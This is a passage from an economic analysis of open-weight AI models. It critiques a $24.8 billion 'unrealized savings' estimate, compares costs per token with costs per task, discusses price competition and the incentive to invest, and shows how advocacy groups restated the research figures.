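- **Local use.** The hospital in the earlier example, which runs a model on its own machines, would lose far more than a price difference.
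- **Fine-tuned models.** A firm that has trained a model on its own data may find no closed equivalent.
- **Pressure on closed prices.** The simulation holds closed models' prices fixed. If their developers raised prices by 10% once open rivals had gone, customers in a $35.1 billion market would pay about $3.4 billion more, nearly three times the top of the range. Much of that would be a transfer to the developers.

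Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they leave out the wider benefits of open models, such as the spread of knowledge to others and the models' use as a base for fine-tuning. They say these benefits may be worth more than the direct savings, but nobody has measured them.

### Cheaper per token and cheaper per task

Both simulations assume that a task takes the same number of tokens on either model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives figures that show how far wrong this can be. They cover the cost of running one fixed set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on several models:

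| Model | Type | Input price | Output price | Cost of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |

GLM-5.2 is about 30% cheaper than Grok 4.5 per token but 11% more expensive for the same work. If GLM also scored higher on some benchmark, a move from Grok to GLM would count as a saving under Nagle and Yue's rule. Kimi K3 is 40% to 50% cheaper than Sol per token but only 29% cheaper for the whole set. In the earlier example, if Qwen needed twice as many tokens as GPT-4.1, the customer's saving would fall from 91% to 82%. The customer would still save money because Qwen's price is so much lower, but doubling the tokens would eliminate the saving where prices are close.

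Discounts for repeated text have a similar effect. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed, such as the conversation an agent sends back at each step. Demirer and colleagues could not observe these discounts in past OpenRouter data, and Nagle and Yue price every token a user sends at the full rate. If 80% of a customer's input to GPT-4.1 is repeated text at a quarter of the normal price, the average input price is $0.80 per million tokens. Moving to Qwen then saves $0.62 per million tokens instead of $1.82, assuming Qwen's host offers no such discount.

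The rule also depends on benchmark scores, and recent specialised tests give mixed results. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on a security benchmark and found that scores varied far less than costs. The open GLM-5.3-flash scored best, at $2 a run. Under the benchmark's normal limit on messages, Kimi K3 led at $27, but its margin over Sol was too small to distinguish from chance. This supports Nagle and Yue's view that many users pay for quality they do not need.

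Closed models had a larger advantage on a test of cancer-treatment decisions. According to *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5% higher than the open GLM-5.1 at 5.5 times the cost. The simulation would correctly leave Claude's users where they are. It is less reliable when a closed model is better in ways that no test measures. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of closed models' most impressive recent gains over open ones do not show up in public benchmarks. If so, Nagle and Yue treat some closed models as inferior when they are not.

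### Why users stay with closed models

Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations for the low use of open models and sort them into two groups, gaps in users' information and preferences that cannot be seen in price and benchmark data.

| Explanation | Group | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks miss quality | Preference | Closed models may be safer, have a better style or invent fewer facts |
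| Switching costs | Preference | Companies have adapted prompts and workflows to one model |
| Liability | Preference | An established vendor can be held to account if something goes wrong |
| Diversification | Preference | A system that divides work among models gains from keeping several |
| Security | Preference | Foreign-trained models or unfamiliar hosts might leak data |
| Experimentation | Preference | Firms may use open models for development or late cost-cutting, not for a first product |
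| Inattention | Information | Users do not keep up with new and cheaper models |
| Caution about brands | Information | Managers feel safe choosing a famous supplier |
| Mistakes about openness | Information | Some believe that using an open model exposes their data |
| Mistakes about origin | Information | Some confuse where a model was trained with where it runs |

How much of the $24.8 billion could be saved depends on why companies stay with closed models. A company that stays because the closed model is more reliable gets something for its money, and moving it could leave both the company and society worse off. A company that stays because it wrongly believes an open model will publish its data is wasting money that better information could save. Nagle and Yue cannot tell these groups apart with their data. They say that low use of open models need not be irrational, and they present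 the estimate as the implicit value that users place on everything besides price and benchmark scores. On that reading, calling it a "saving" is misleading.

Other research does not settle the question. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community of people who run open models themselves, notes that there is little empirical work on why users adopt or avoid them. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, finds almost no relationship between a model's cost and its total use. It concludes that people use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of lower-value work. That fits the preference explanations, but inattentive buyers would also respond little to price.

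Switching costs are the easiest explanation to test with numbers. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an MIT Sloan article about the research, states that the $25 billion estimate leaves them out. In the article, Nagle agrees that they are a valid concern and says that switching may be costly in the short run but cheaper in the long run. The simulation also lets every customer change models each week at no cost.

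Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on a closed model, could save 70% by switching, and would have to spend $100,000 to rewrite and test its system. The switch would take about 14 months to pay for itself, a long time in a market where Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten leading models of December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. A company that spends $1 million a month would recover the same $100,000 in less than a week. Large users therefore have the strongest reason to switch. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

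In Menlo Ventures' survey of 150 technical leaders in summer 2025, only 11% had changed vendor in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had not switched at all. Those who changed models did so for performance, not price. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but Demirer and colleagues also found, in data from Microsoft's cloud service, that firms rarely split their work between models. More than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to one model.

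### Who would gain, and whether they need open weights

Even if users could switch without any trouble, their savings would be larger than the gain to society. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition among hosts, not to differences in the cost of serving. If they are right, most of the money saved is profit that closed developers would lose. Suppose that GPT-4.1 costs $0.50 per million tokens to serve and Qwen $0.15. A customer who switches saves $1.82, OpenAI loses $1.50, and Qwen's host gains $0.03. Society gains $0.35, less than a fifth of the customer's saving.

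Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if Chinese developers rely on distillation, as some closed laboratories allege, open models depend largely on spending by those laboratories. Part of the closed laboratories' margin, which customers avoid by switching, would then have financed the model they switch to.

Prices would also change if users switched on this scale. In the simulation's middle case, customers save about 70% after paying the hosts of open models. Closed developers therefore lose more than 70% of their revenue, yet the simulation assumes they never cut prices. Their prices are stable in normal times. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks and open ones in 10.5%. But a developer facing losses this large would respond. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes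 a model in which a closed developer's best response to open rivals is to lower prices for mid-range users. Those customers would then gain without switching, entirely at the developer's expense.

Moving 79% of closed models' tokens to open models would roughly quadruple their traffic on OpenRouter. The companies hosting open models would need many more chips, and in the short run they would probably raise prices or turn customers away. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Taboga.

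Lower prices would lead people to use more tokens, which the simulation doesn't account for. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when customers choose between hosts of the same model, a 1% lower price is associated with slightly more than 1% extra use. The response of the whole market is probably weaker, but any increase in use would make bills fall by less than Nagle and Yue calculate, while giving users some extra value.

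Some of the savings do not depend on open weights. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that users could get part of them by moving from an expensive closed model to a newer closed one that is better and cheaper. They do not say how much, but their reverse simulation allows a rough guess. If everyone switched to open models, the market's spending would fall from $35.1 billion to about $10.3 billion. If closed substitutes for those open models cost 24% to 84% more, as they did for the open models people actually used, using them instead would add $2.5 billion to $8.7 billion to spending. Only that much of the $24.8 billion in savings would then depend on open models.

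The guess could be too low, because the open models that replace leading closed ones are stronger than average and may have fewer cheap closed rivals. It could also be too high, because some of the $10.3 billion would still go to closed models that no open model beats. Nagle and Yue could settle this with data they already have by running a third simulation that moves users only between closed models.

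### What has changed since 2025

The $24.8 billion estimate comes from a draft dated 18 November 2025 and is based on the market that summer. Taboga still quoted the rounded $25 billion in October 2026, but added that newer data show the usage pattern behind it has partly reversed. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories had fallen to 23% of OpenRouter's tokens by July 2026.

The market has grown a lot since 2025. Anthropic alone reached a yearly revenue rate of $44 billion by mid-May 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). That includes subscriptions and other products as well as API sales, but it exceeds the $35.1 billion that Nagle and Yue assigned to the whole API market in 2025. Multiplying the larger market by the 2025 figure of 70.6% would overstate the savings still available, because many of the customers who could save by switching have now done so.

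CLSA's figures for September 2026 imply that customers were spending about $435 million a year on open models through OpenRouter. If losing open models would still raise their users' bills by 24% to 84%, the realised value on OpenRouter alone would be roughly $100 million to $365 million a year, compared with $2 million to $6 million in 2025. OpenRouter's share of the market has probably changed, so the new figure cannot simply be scaled up to the whole market as Nagle and Yue scaled up theirs.

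Whether the 24% to 84% range still holds depends on how open models' prices compare with those of the closest closed models. In the 2026 journal version of their study, Demirer and colleagues still estimate that open models are about 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones. But some of the strongest open models no longer sell at a deep discount. Sol is the cheapest closed model in Taboga's comparison that scores above the open model Kimi K3, and running the same tests costs 41% more on Sol than on Kimi K3.

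## Effects beyond the user's bill: competition, adaptation and the incentive to invest

Nagle and Yue's estimates hold closed models' prices and the set of available models fixed, but open models may change both. They may force closed developers to charge less, and they let outsiders build things that no closed developer would sell. They may also change how much laboratories spend on the next model, which could reduce the value of open models rather than add to it.

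### Pressure on closed models' prices

A closed developer that raises its price risks losing customers to an open model, and that risk can hold the price down even if few customers leave. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares open-weight models to generic medicines and draws on the theory of contestable markets, in which the possibility that a competitor will enter the market restrains the prices of a seller with no active rival. Estimates based on direct use of open models miss this benefit because the people who gain are still paying for closed models.

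Much of what customers gain from lower prices would be a transfer from developers. Suppose closed developers sell $30 billion of tokens a year, spend 30% of that on serving them, and cut prices by 10% because of open rivals. Existing customers save $3 billion, which the developers lose. If customers also use 8% more tokens because of the lower price, society gains about $1.6 billion, nearly all of it the developers' profit on the extra tokens. If they use no more tokens, society gains nothing.

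To detect this pressure, a researcher could follow closed prices around the release of a strong open model. A convincing test needs three things:

- a release that closed developers did not expect and that did not coincide with a launch of their own
- a comparison group of closed models far above the open model in ability, which benefit from the same falling costs but face less new competition
- the prices customers actually pay, including discounts and the launch prices of new models

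Listed prices alone would be misleading because closed developers rarely change them. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions often launch at the old version's price, as Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did. A closed developer may respond to competition by offering a better model at the same price, which a study of listed prices would miss.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) comes closest to testing whether competition lowers prices. It uses 62 model prices from 2020 to 2026 to find the date when the trend changed most. That date was May 2024, the month DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens, and Du concludes that competition had begun to drive prices. But OpenAI had already cut its price from $30 for the original GPT-4 to $10 for GPT-4 Turbo six months earlier, and it launched GPT-4o at $5 in the same month as V2. Choosing the date with the largest change from many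 possible dates also makes the break look more certain than it is, and only 16 of the prices come before it.

The prices of the most expensive models do not fall steadily in Du's data. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, entered in early 2025 at $0.55, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du's figure for reasoning models in the next quarter was $10, even though R1 was the release most likely to pull closed prices down.

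Prices also fall for other reasons. Demirer and colleagues' 2026 article, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, names more efficient models, better hardware and competition, including among closed developers. The Toulouse School of Economics suggests that developers put growth ahead of short-term profit. According to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released cheap, strong models within eight days in July 2026. Only Moonshot was about to publish its weights.

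### Do customers move between closed and open models?

Open models can restrain the prices of closed models only if customers would switch to them. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) examined three launches on OpenRouter in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of DeepSeek's and Meta's open models did not visibly change. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without obviously drawing traffic from other models, which suggests that it brought in new use. Fradkin left open how demand responds to price.

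Demirer and colleagues extended this work to more launches and found the same contrast. They estimated how customers respond to price by comparing only hosts of the same open model, so their estimate does not show whether customers would leave Claude for DeepSeek.

A student study by Lisk (2026), *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, uses weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate how a change in one product's price affects use of others. Because individual models' prices barely moved, Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices shift as the mix of models changes. When one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group (open or closed) rises by about 1.3%. Use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%.

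This suggests that open models put little pressure on closed prices, but the evidence has some limits. Lisk divided models into open and closed in advance and did not test other divisions, such as cheap and expensive. Lisk also found that a 10% price rise reduces a product's use by only about 8%. If so, sellers would earn more by charging more, so either the estimate understates how much use falls or sellers are giving up profit to grow. The data also end before the surge in spending on open models during 2026.

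None of these studies estimates what closed models would cost if open ones did not exist, but a test may soon be possible. Alderson reports that Meta has stopped releasing the weights of its newest models, that Alibaba increasingly offers its own only through a paid service, and that others have added licence conditions. If open weights do hold prices down, the prices of closed models should fall more slowly, or rise, for the kinds of model whose weights developers stop releasing.

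### What outsiders build on the weights

Habibi (2025) explains in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that adapting a model can take as few as 10,000 examples and a small fraction of the cost of training one. Open weights therefore let people who could never train a model adapt one to their needs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Like the download figures, this count is weak evidence of value.

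A count of money saved would leave out benefits such as better AI for speakers of small languages. Suppose 200,000 people speak a language that closed models handle badly, and each would pay $10 a year for an assistant that handled it well. That $2 million a year is too little to interest a large laboratory, but a university could adapt an open-weight model for $300,000 and leave the speakers far better off. If closed models already handled the language passably and the improvement were worth only $1 a year to each speaker, the first-year benefit of $200,000 would be less than the cost.

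Such projects may not need the strongest models. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's users chose much weaker models for translation than for programming, and paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation. An open model several months behind the frontier may therefore be good enough, although their data do not separate small languages from large ones.

The value of open weights depends even more on the alternative for organisations that may not send data outside. Suppose the hospital that would gain $500,000 a year from AI could run an open model on its own machines for $50,000. Without open weights, it would lose $450,000 if it had to go without AI, but $150,000 if a closed developer would install its model at the hospital for $200,000. A national total would require the number of such organisations and the share that closed developers would serve on site, and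 none of the studies discussed here has either figure.

The evidence on research is better. Habibi matched publication records with GitHub activity and found a significant rise in research-related work among language-model researchers after Meta released LLaMA. The study is one of the few attempts to isolate an effect of open weights themselves. But it measures activity, and some of those researchers would otherwise have done useful work on something else.

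In an open letter of July 2026, Microsoft (2026) argues that open models also help security research, because defenders need capable models to simulate attacks and many teams can find and fix flaws in an open model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed the letter, including Nvidia and Amazon, which sell the chips and computing that open models run on. Attackers can use the same weights, so the benefit to defenders is only part of the effect on security.

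### Access that a supplier cannot withdraw

A customer of a closed model can lose access to it overnight. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and export controls temporarily shut down its Claude Fable 5 model. Nobody can switch off weights that a firm has already downloaded. Jared James Grogan argues, in an essay quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), that the designation sped up an existing move to open models. Mozilla's chief technology officer argued in the Wall Street Journal that everyday AI has become critical infrastructure and should not depend on permission, according to Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences*.

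An open model protects a firm against losing access to its AI supplier, and economists would value that protection as insurance. Suppose a firm gains $200,000 a day from AI and faces a 5% chance each year of losing its supplier for ten days, for an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A contract with a second closed supplier would also protect the firm, except when both suppliers fail together. If that happens in one cutoff out of five, the second supplier is worth $80,000 a year, and an open model adds at most $20,000 to that.

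The open model is worth more where one government could cut off every closed supplier at once, a realistic worry for a firm outside the United States. It is worth less to a firm that has no machines to run it on and would depend on a host. None of the studies discussed here estimates either probability. The amount firms spend to keep an open model ready as a backup would roughly measure how much they value the protection.

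### A model of how developers choose openness

All of these benefits depend on somebody releasing weights. Companies decide how open to be with their own profits in mind, and a rule or subsidy will change what they choose. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* works through that choice over two periods:

1. An incumbent developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to disclose. More disclosure makes its model easier to adapt.
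2. A deployer, meaning a firm that builds a product on the model, decides how much to spend on adapting it. The more people use the product, the more the deployer learns about that particular model.
3. A rival developer enters in the second period. The incumbent's disclosures make the rival's model easier to adapt too, while the deployer's experience favours staying.
4. The deployer stays or switches.

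Openness therefore wins business now and may lose it later. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns:

| Strategy | Learning | Fee | Openness | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | weak | high | full | deployer switches |
| Defend | stronger | high | restricted | deployer stays |
| Dominate | strongest | low | greater, but partial | deployer stays |

When learning is weak, the incumbent cannot keep the deployer at a reasonable cost, so it earns what it can in the first period. When learning is strong, a low fee is worthwhile because heavy early use ties the deployer to the model. Openness first falls and then rises as learning strengthens.

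A rule that requires full openness can lower total welfare. Suppose an incumbent that would choose Dominate generates welfare of $60 million in the first period and $50 million in the second. Under the rule, it can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises its fee, and the deployer adapts the model less. Welfare falls to $45 million in the first period and rises to $58 million in the second, when the rival's model is easier to adapt, so the total drops from $110 million to $103 million. This "openness trap" can disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to another model.

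The model is an imperfect guide to open-weight releases because its incumbent collects a fee even at full openness, whereas rival hosts can undercut a developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence. It also holds the quality of the underlying AI models fixed, so it describes spending on adaptation but cannot show whether openness reduces spending on training.

### Does openness pay for the developer?

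Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to measure the developer's payoff. They cover 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and give each a score for openness based on its weights, licence, data, documentation, and ease of adaptation and use. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how openness and quality affect the number of developers who build on a model each month.
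2. Estimate how that number affects the owner's next model. A hundred more developers go with a gain of 0.05 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.
3. Choose a cost of openness that makes the owners' observed choices look sensible, assuming a short-term value of 2.5 per developer attracted.
4. Hold that cost fixed and work out how much of it short-term benefits cover and how much the owner must expect from better future models.

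They conclude that short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs, so owners must be releasing models for later gains. They find a clear short-term benefit only for Qwen. They also find that openness attracts fewer extra developers as models improve. By their estimates, the effect turns negative at a quality of about 0.43, perhaps because few developers can run the largest models themselves.

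The result depends heavily on the method. Jamison and Yu assume that every owner chooses the most profitable degree of openness, so they count any cost that short-term benefits do not cover as expected future gain. They would therefore attribute expected future gains even to an owner that released a model by mistake or to please a government. The fourth step puts the short-term value per developer at 0.03, about 80 times less than the 2.5 assumed in the third. When they start from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5, the estimated cost parameter ranges from 0.002 to 211. Future gains still outweigh short-term benefits each time, but the estimates do not give them a dollar value.

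The link to better future models is also uncertain. It rests on 62 pairs of successive models, and a laboratory with popular models may improve quickly for other reasons, such as a larger budget.

Habibi's evidence on developers' choices needs fewer assumptions. A model that leads the best open model by 10 points on a 100-point scale is 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. Large technology companies are more likely than other for-profit developers to release comparable models. Habibi attributes this to their existing products, which improve when outsiders improve the model. The pattern suggests that the strongest models are the least likely to become open without outside pressure.

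### Do free weights discourage new models?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, made the best-known case against open weights in July 2026. "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist," he wrote on X, because they "deter further AI capex". *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball thinks open models spread existing abilities about as well as closed ones do, but slow the arrival of new ones, since few investors will pay for a training run if a free model soon matches the result.

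Ball had described the mechanism a month earlier, in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes. Laboratories recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, and then "competition emerges, and margins compress". Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a model that earns $250 million a month while it leads and $25 million a month afterwards. If open models take four months to catch up, the laboratory has just broken even. If they take two and a half months, it has recovered $625 million and needs another 15 months to earn the rest, by which time the model is probably obsolete.

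The complaint resembles complaints about dumping, in which a foreign company sells below cost and drives out the producers who would have made the next generation of the product. Alderson's comparison with generic medicines can also support Ball's argument, because a patent gives a drug company years to recover its costs before generics arrive, whereas open models trail by months. Ball expects governments to eventually pay for AI as a public good, and he calls that outcome dystopian in a passage quoted in BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*.

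Critics pointed out that Ball works for OpenAI, which sells closed models, although it also releases some open ones and later signed Microsoft's letter. That interest is relevant but does not refute Ball's argument. Habibi's theory gives the argument some support, since it predicts that when good open models exist, only larger firms will find it worthwhile to develop new ones. It also predicts that a firm with a wide lead may gain from slowing its open rivals, for example through regulation.

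Several replies dispute what Ball counts as progress. According to Chizhik, Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that putting AI to use is also a form of acceleration. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. continuouswritting, in *Open-source communism*, objects that AI has not behaved like the markets Ball bases his intuitions on.

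The most substantial reply is that a shared foundation moves investment elsewhere. Once Linux was free, companies had less reason to write their own operating systems and could spend the money on the software that runs on top. Habibi gives the example of ironmakers in Britain's Cleveland district, who freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces in the nineteenth century. On this view, free weights would shift spending from near-identical training runs towards applications, chips and specialised models.

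Ball's argument is strongest on the funding of training, where the comparison with Linux is weakest. Thousands of programmers share the cost of improving Linux, whereas somebody has to pay for one very large training run. Jamison and Yu point out that outsiders contribute mostly data and experience, which the owner may use in the next version. Companies that profit from other products can pay for training, as Meta did with Llama, but Meta's withdrawal shows that they can also stop.

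Ball's argument also has a gap. Closed rivals compress margins too, as they did in July 2026, so open models shorten the profitable period only if they arrive before the next strong closed model. That period has not disappeared, since Anthropic's revenue reached a yearly rate of $44 billion in May 2026 while open models trailed by only a few months, although revenue might have grown faster without them.

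### What would settle the argument

Both sides make predictions that data could test:

| Evidence | If Ball is right | If the reply is right |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model's profit after a comparable open release | falls sharply, and more than after a closed rival's release | falls about as much as after a closed rival's release |
| Laboratories' training budgets after an unexpected open release | shrink, or grow more slowly than planned | hold up, or the money moves to applications and chips |
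| Who pays for the next open models | governments, or companies that copy closed ones | hosts, users and firms with related products |
| New abilities at the frontier | arrive more slowly | arrive as fast, or faster |

The first row would be the most informative because it tests the step Ball's argument depends on. Laboratories have monthly profit figures for each model but do not normally publish them. Share prices around a surprise release are easier to obtain, but they reflect the earnings investors expect, which can fall while a company's research spending rises. The last row is the hardest to test because nobody can observe how fast the frontier would have moved without open models.

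Even a proven fall in investment would not by itself show that open weights do harm. Laboratories training similar models in parallel duplicate much of the cost, so society may lose little if one drops out. Demirer and colleagues found in December 2025 that nine tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models well below the best available, so most users would not notice slower progress at the frontier until later, when it affected the cheaper models that build on earlier, expensive ones. An analyst who credits open weights with lower prices today should therefore also allow for the possibility of weaker models in future, though neither effect has yet been measured.

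## How advocacy figures are made and how well they hold up

Economists have measured few of the effects described in the previous section, but campaigners for open models often quote precise figures. Many come from *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, which Meta commissioned and the Linux Foundation published in May 2025. The other main source is Nagle and Yue's estimate of $24.8 billion. Both have reached the public mostly through press releases, advertisements and policy papers, whose writers often changed what the figures mean.

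### A report built from other reports

Linux Foundation researcher Anna Hermansen was the lead author of the May 2025 report. It reviews academic and industry literature and adds some of the foundation's own data, according to Jackson (2025) in *Open Source AI*. Its original evidence is therefore mainly the foundation's survey responses, and the rest depends on the quality of the studies it cites.

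Frank Nagle's blog post for the foundation, *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025), summarises the report and repeats its list of questions for future research. The list includes a detailed comparison of what open and proprietary AI cost in different industries and sizes of company, and the return on investment in open AI. The report thus leaves open two questions that its publicity seems to settle.

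Some of the post's evidence concerns software. Nagle cites studies of start-ups in countries that contribute more open-source code, and of what happened after Meta donated PyTorch, a programming library for building models, to the foundation. In a later interview for TFiR's *Why Enterprises Waste $25B on AI Models*, Nagle said that open weights are "a little bit different" because no outside community contributes improvements back.

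Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* names Llama as an example of open source AI in its first line. ITPro's *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper* reports the Open Source Initiative's complaint that Meta "keeps on falsely promoting Llama as open source". The label also matters economically, because Llama's licence limits users once they reach a certain commercial scale, which an open-source licence could not do.

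### "3.5 times more"

Meta told readers that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more if open-source software did not exist, and that open models "will drive even more cost savings" as AI spreads. The 3.5 figure comes from Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's study, which covers software, not AI models. The claim about open models is a prediction, and Meta gives no number for it. Both claims appear in a sentence that begins "Researchers estimate", which makes the prediction look like a research finding.

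Nagle and Yue later produced the closest equivalent estimate for AI models. In their reverse simulation, total market spending would rise by between 1.0% and 3.5% if open models vanished. The software claim implies an increase of about 260%, at least 70 times as large. Part of the gap exists because the two studies make opposite assumptions about whether users can buy a substitute. Even so, the software multiplier of 3.5 should not be applied to AI.

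### What the 89% counts

The claim that 89% of organisations using AI also use open-source AI has at least four versions:

- Meta's announcement says that they use it "in some form".
- Nagle says that they have it "somewhere in their infrastructure".
- A paid message in Axios, Meta's *New research*, refers to "some form of open source technology in their AI infrastructure".
- TFiR's *How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Economics, Talent, and Innovation* reports that 89% of adopters "said their AI stack is open source".

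The last version is much stronger than the others. A company with one open-source component satisfies the first three, but the last suggests that everything the company uses is open.

The Axios wording is probably the most accurate, and it covers far more than models. Nagle and Yue point out that every layer of AI uses open-source software, such as PyTorch for training, vLLM for running models and LangChain for building applications. A bank could send every request to Anthropic's Claude through a LangChain application and still count toward the 89%. That share is also unremarkable next to ordinary software, where a 2022 study found open-source components in up to 98% of codebases, according to *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), a policy paper from the venture capital firm a16z.

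Nagle separately reports that about 63% of companies actively use open models. This is a share of all companies, so it could agree with the 89% of AI adopters if about 71% of companies had adopted AI. But a second paid message, Meta's *AI for all*, cites a survey in which just over half of organisations used open-source AI technologies. The 89% should not be quoted as the share of companies that use open-weight models. It also does not measure how much companies use them, and Menlo Ventures put open models' share of enterprise workloads at 11% in the same year.

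The survey's respondents may not be typical either. TFiR traces the 89% to the Linux Foundation's generative AI survey, probably the one it ran in 2024. For its *2024 Generative AI Survey* (2024), the foundation invited responses from professionals who knew how their organisations used generative AI. It offered them 30% off its training courses and promised a donation to help open-source developers travel to events. Both rewards appeal most to people who already work with open source. If such people were three times as likely to respond as others, a true share of 73% would appear as 89%.

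### "Cheaper to deploy"

Two thirds of the organisations surveyed believe that open-source AI is cheaper to deploy than proprietary models. This is an opinion, and many respondents have probably never run the same job on both kinds of model. The report calls for a detailed cost comparison, which suggests its authors knew that the survey had not measured costs.

Whether the opinion is right depends on how much a company uses AI and who runs the model. Suppose a company pays $1.86 per million tokens for a closed model, the average on OpenRouter in summer 2025, and could instead run an open model on a rented machine for $1,500 a month. At 100 million tokens a month, the closed model costs $186, about an eighth of the machine's rent. At 2 billion tokens, the closed model costs $3,720, so renting the machine saves more than half. A small company could also pay a host about $23 to run the open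 model for its 100 million tokens. All three arrangements are ways to "deploy" AI, and Meta does not say which one respondents had in mind.

Meta also describes the companion finding inconsistently. At the top of its announcement, it says nearly half of organisations cite cost savings as "a major reason" for choosing open source. Further down, it attributes this view to nearly half of "those organizations" that believe open source is cheaper, which would be only a third of the total. Nagle calls savings "a primary reason". Meta is also inconsistent about pay, saying in its announcement that AI skills could raise wages by up to 20% and in its Axios message that they could do so by over 20%.

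### Industry gains that belong to AI as a whole

The largest sums come from the consulting firm McKinsey. Meta's announcement cites $170 billion to $290 billion for advanced manufacturing and $150 billion to $260 billion for health care. It correctly describes both as gains from AI, but in a passage on how open-source AI will transform the two industries. Meta went further in the Axios message, which states under the words "the economic value of open source AI" that open-source AI "is projected to boost" construction by $90 billion to $150 billion and agriculture by $40 billion to $70 billion.

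Estimates of the value of all AI cannot be used as estimates for open models. Scaling the manufacturing range by open models' 11% share of enterprise workloads would give $19 billion to $32 billion. Even that would overstate what open weights add, because most of those manufacturers could have used a closed model instead.

Meta's second message similarly follows a sentence on how open source is "revolutionizing" agriculture with a forecast that AI in agriculture will grow from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $4.7 billion by 2028. The forecast measures sales, so it is not comparable with the $40 billion to $70 billion figure, and neither figure separates open models from closed ones.

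The Linux Foundation has used the same approach in later reports. *The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies* (Hermansen and Sandberg, 2025) leads with an estimate that AI adoption could raise productivity in some Pacific Rim economies by up to $3.8 trillion through 2038. *The Value of Open Source AI for the Canadian Economy* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) opens with forecasts that AI could add up to 9% to Canada's GDP by 2035. A report on India that the Linux Foundation (2026) produced with Meta does have a headline figure about open-source AI, but the figure, that 76% of Indian start-ups use it, measures adoption rather than value.

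### How "unrealised" disappeared

Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion figure differs because the original claim was careful. They call it "potential unrealized consumer savings" in their introduction, and Nagle described it as "annual unrealized value" in a post quoted by ITPro. The abstract, which far more people read, calls it only "additional consumer savings".

Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have "generated $25 billion in consumer savings for the year". They kept the conditional but dropped the word "unrealized" and the rule that users switch only where an open model is cheaper and scores higher. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, has the same omission but keeps "potentially" and refers to savings for consumers and businesses. Mentioning businesses helps because Nagle and Yue use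 "consumer" for anyone who buys tokens, and most of those buyers are probably companies.

The trade press presented the estimate as waste. TFiR ran one interview with Nagle under the headline "Why Enterprises Waste $25B on AI Models", although in it Nagle gives sound reasons for paying more, such as "the ability to have somebody to call if something goes wrong". A second TFiR interview, *Enterprises Leave $24.8B on Table by Choosing Closed AI Models*, quotes Nagle as saying that open models catch up "almost within three or four weeks". The paper puts the delay at three to six months, and Eastwood's MIT article gives 13 weeks, so Nagle may have meant months.

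In July 2026, Gartner's *Exploit the Open GenAI Model Cost Arbitrage to Expand Product Margins* presented a similar sum as a business opportunity. It says that software companies and system integrators that move work to open-weight models "will unlock a $25B cost arbitrage". The abstract gives no source for the figure, but its size and the reasoning behind it match Nagle and Yue's so closely that it probably comes from them.

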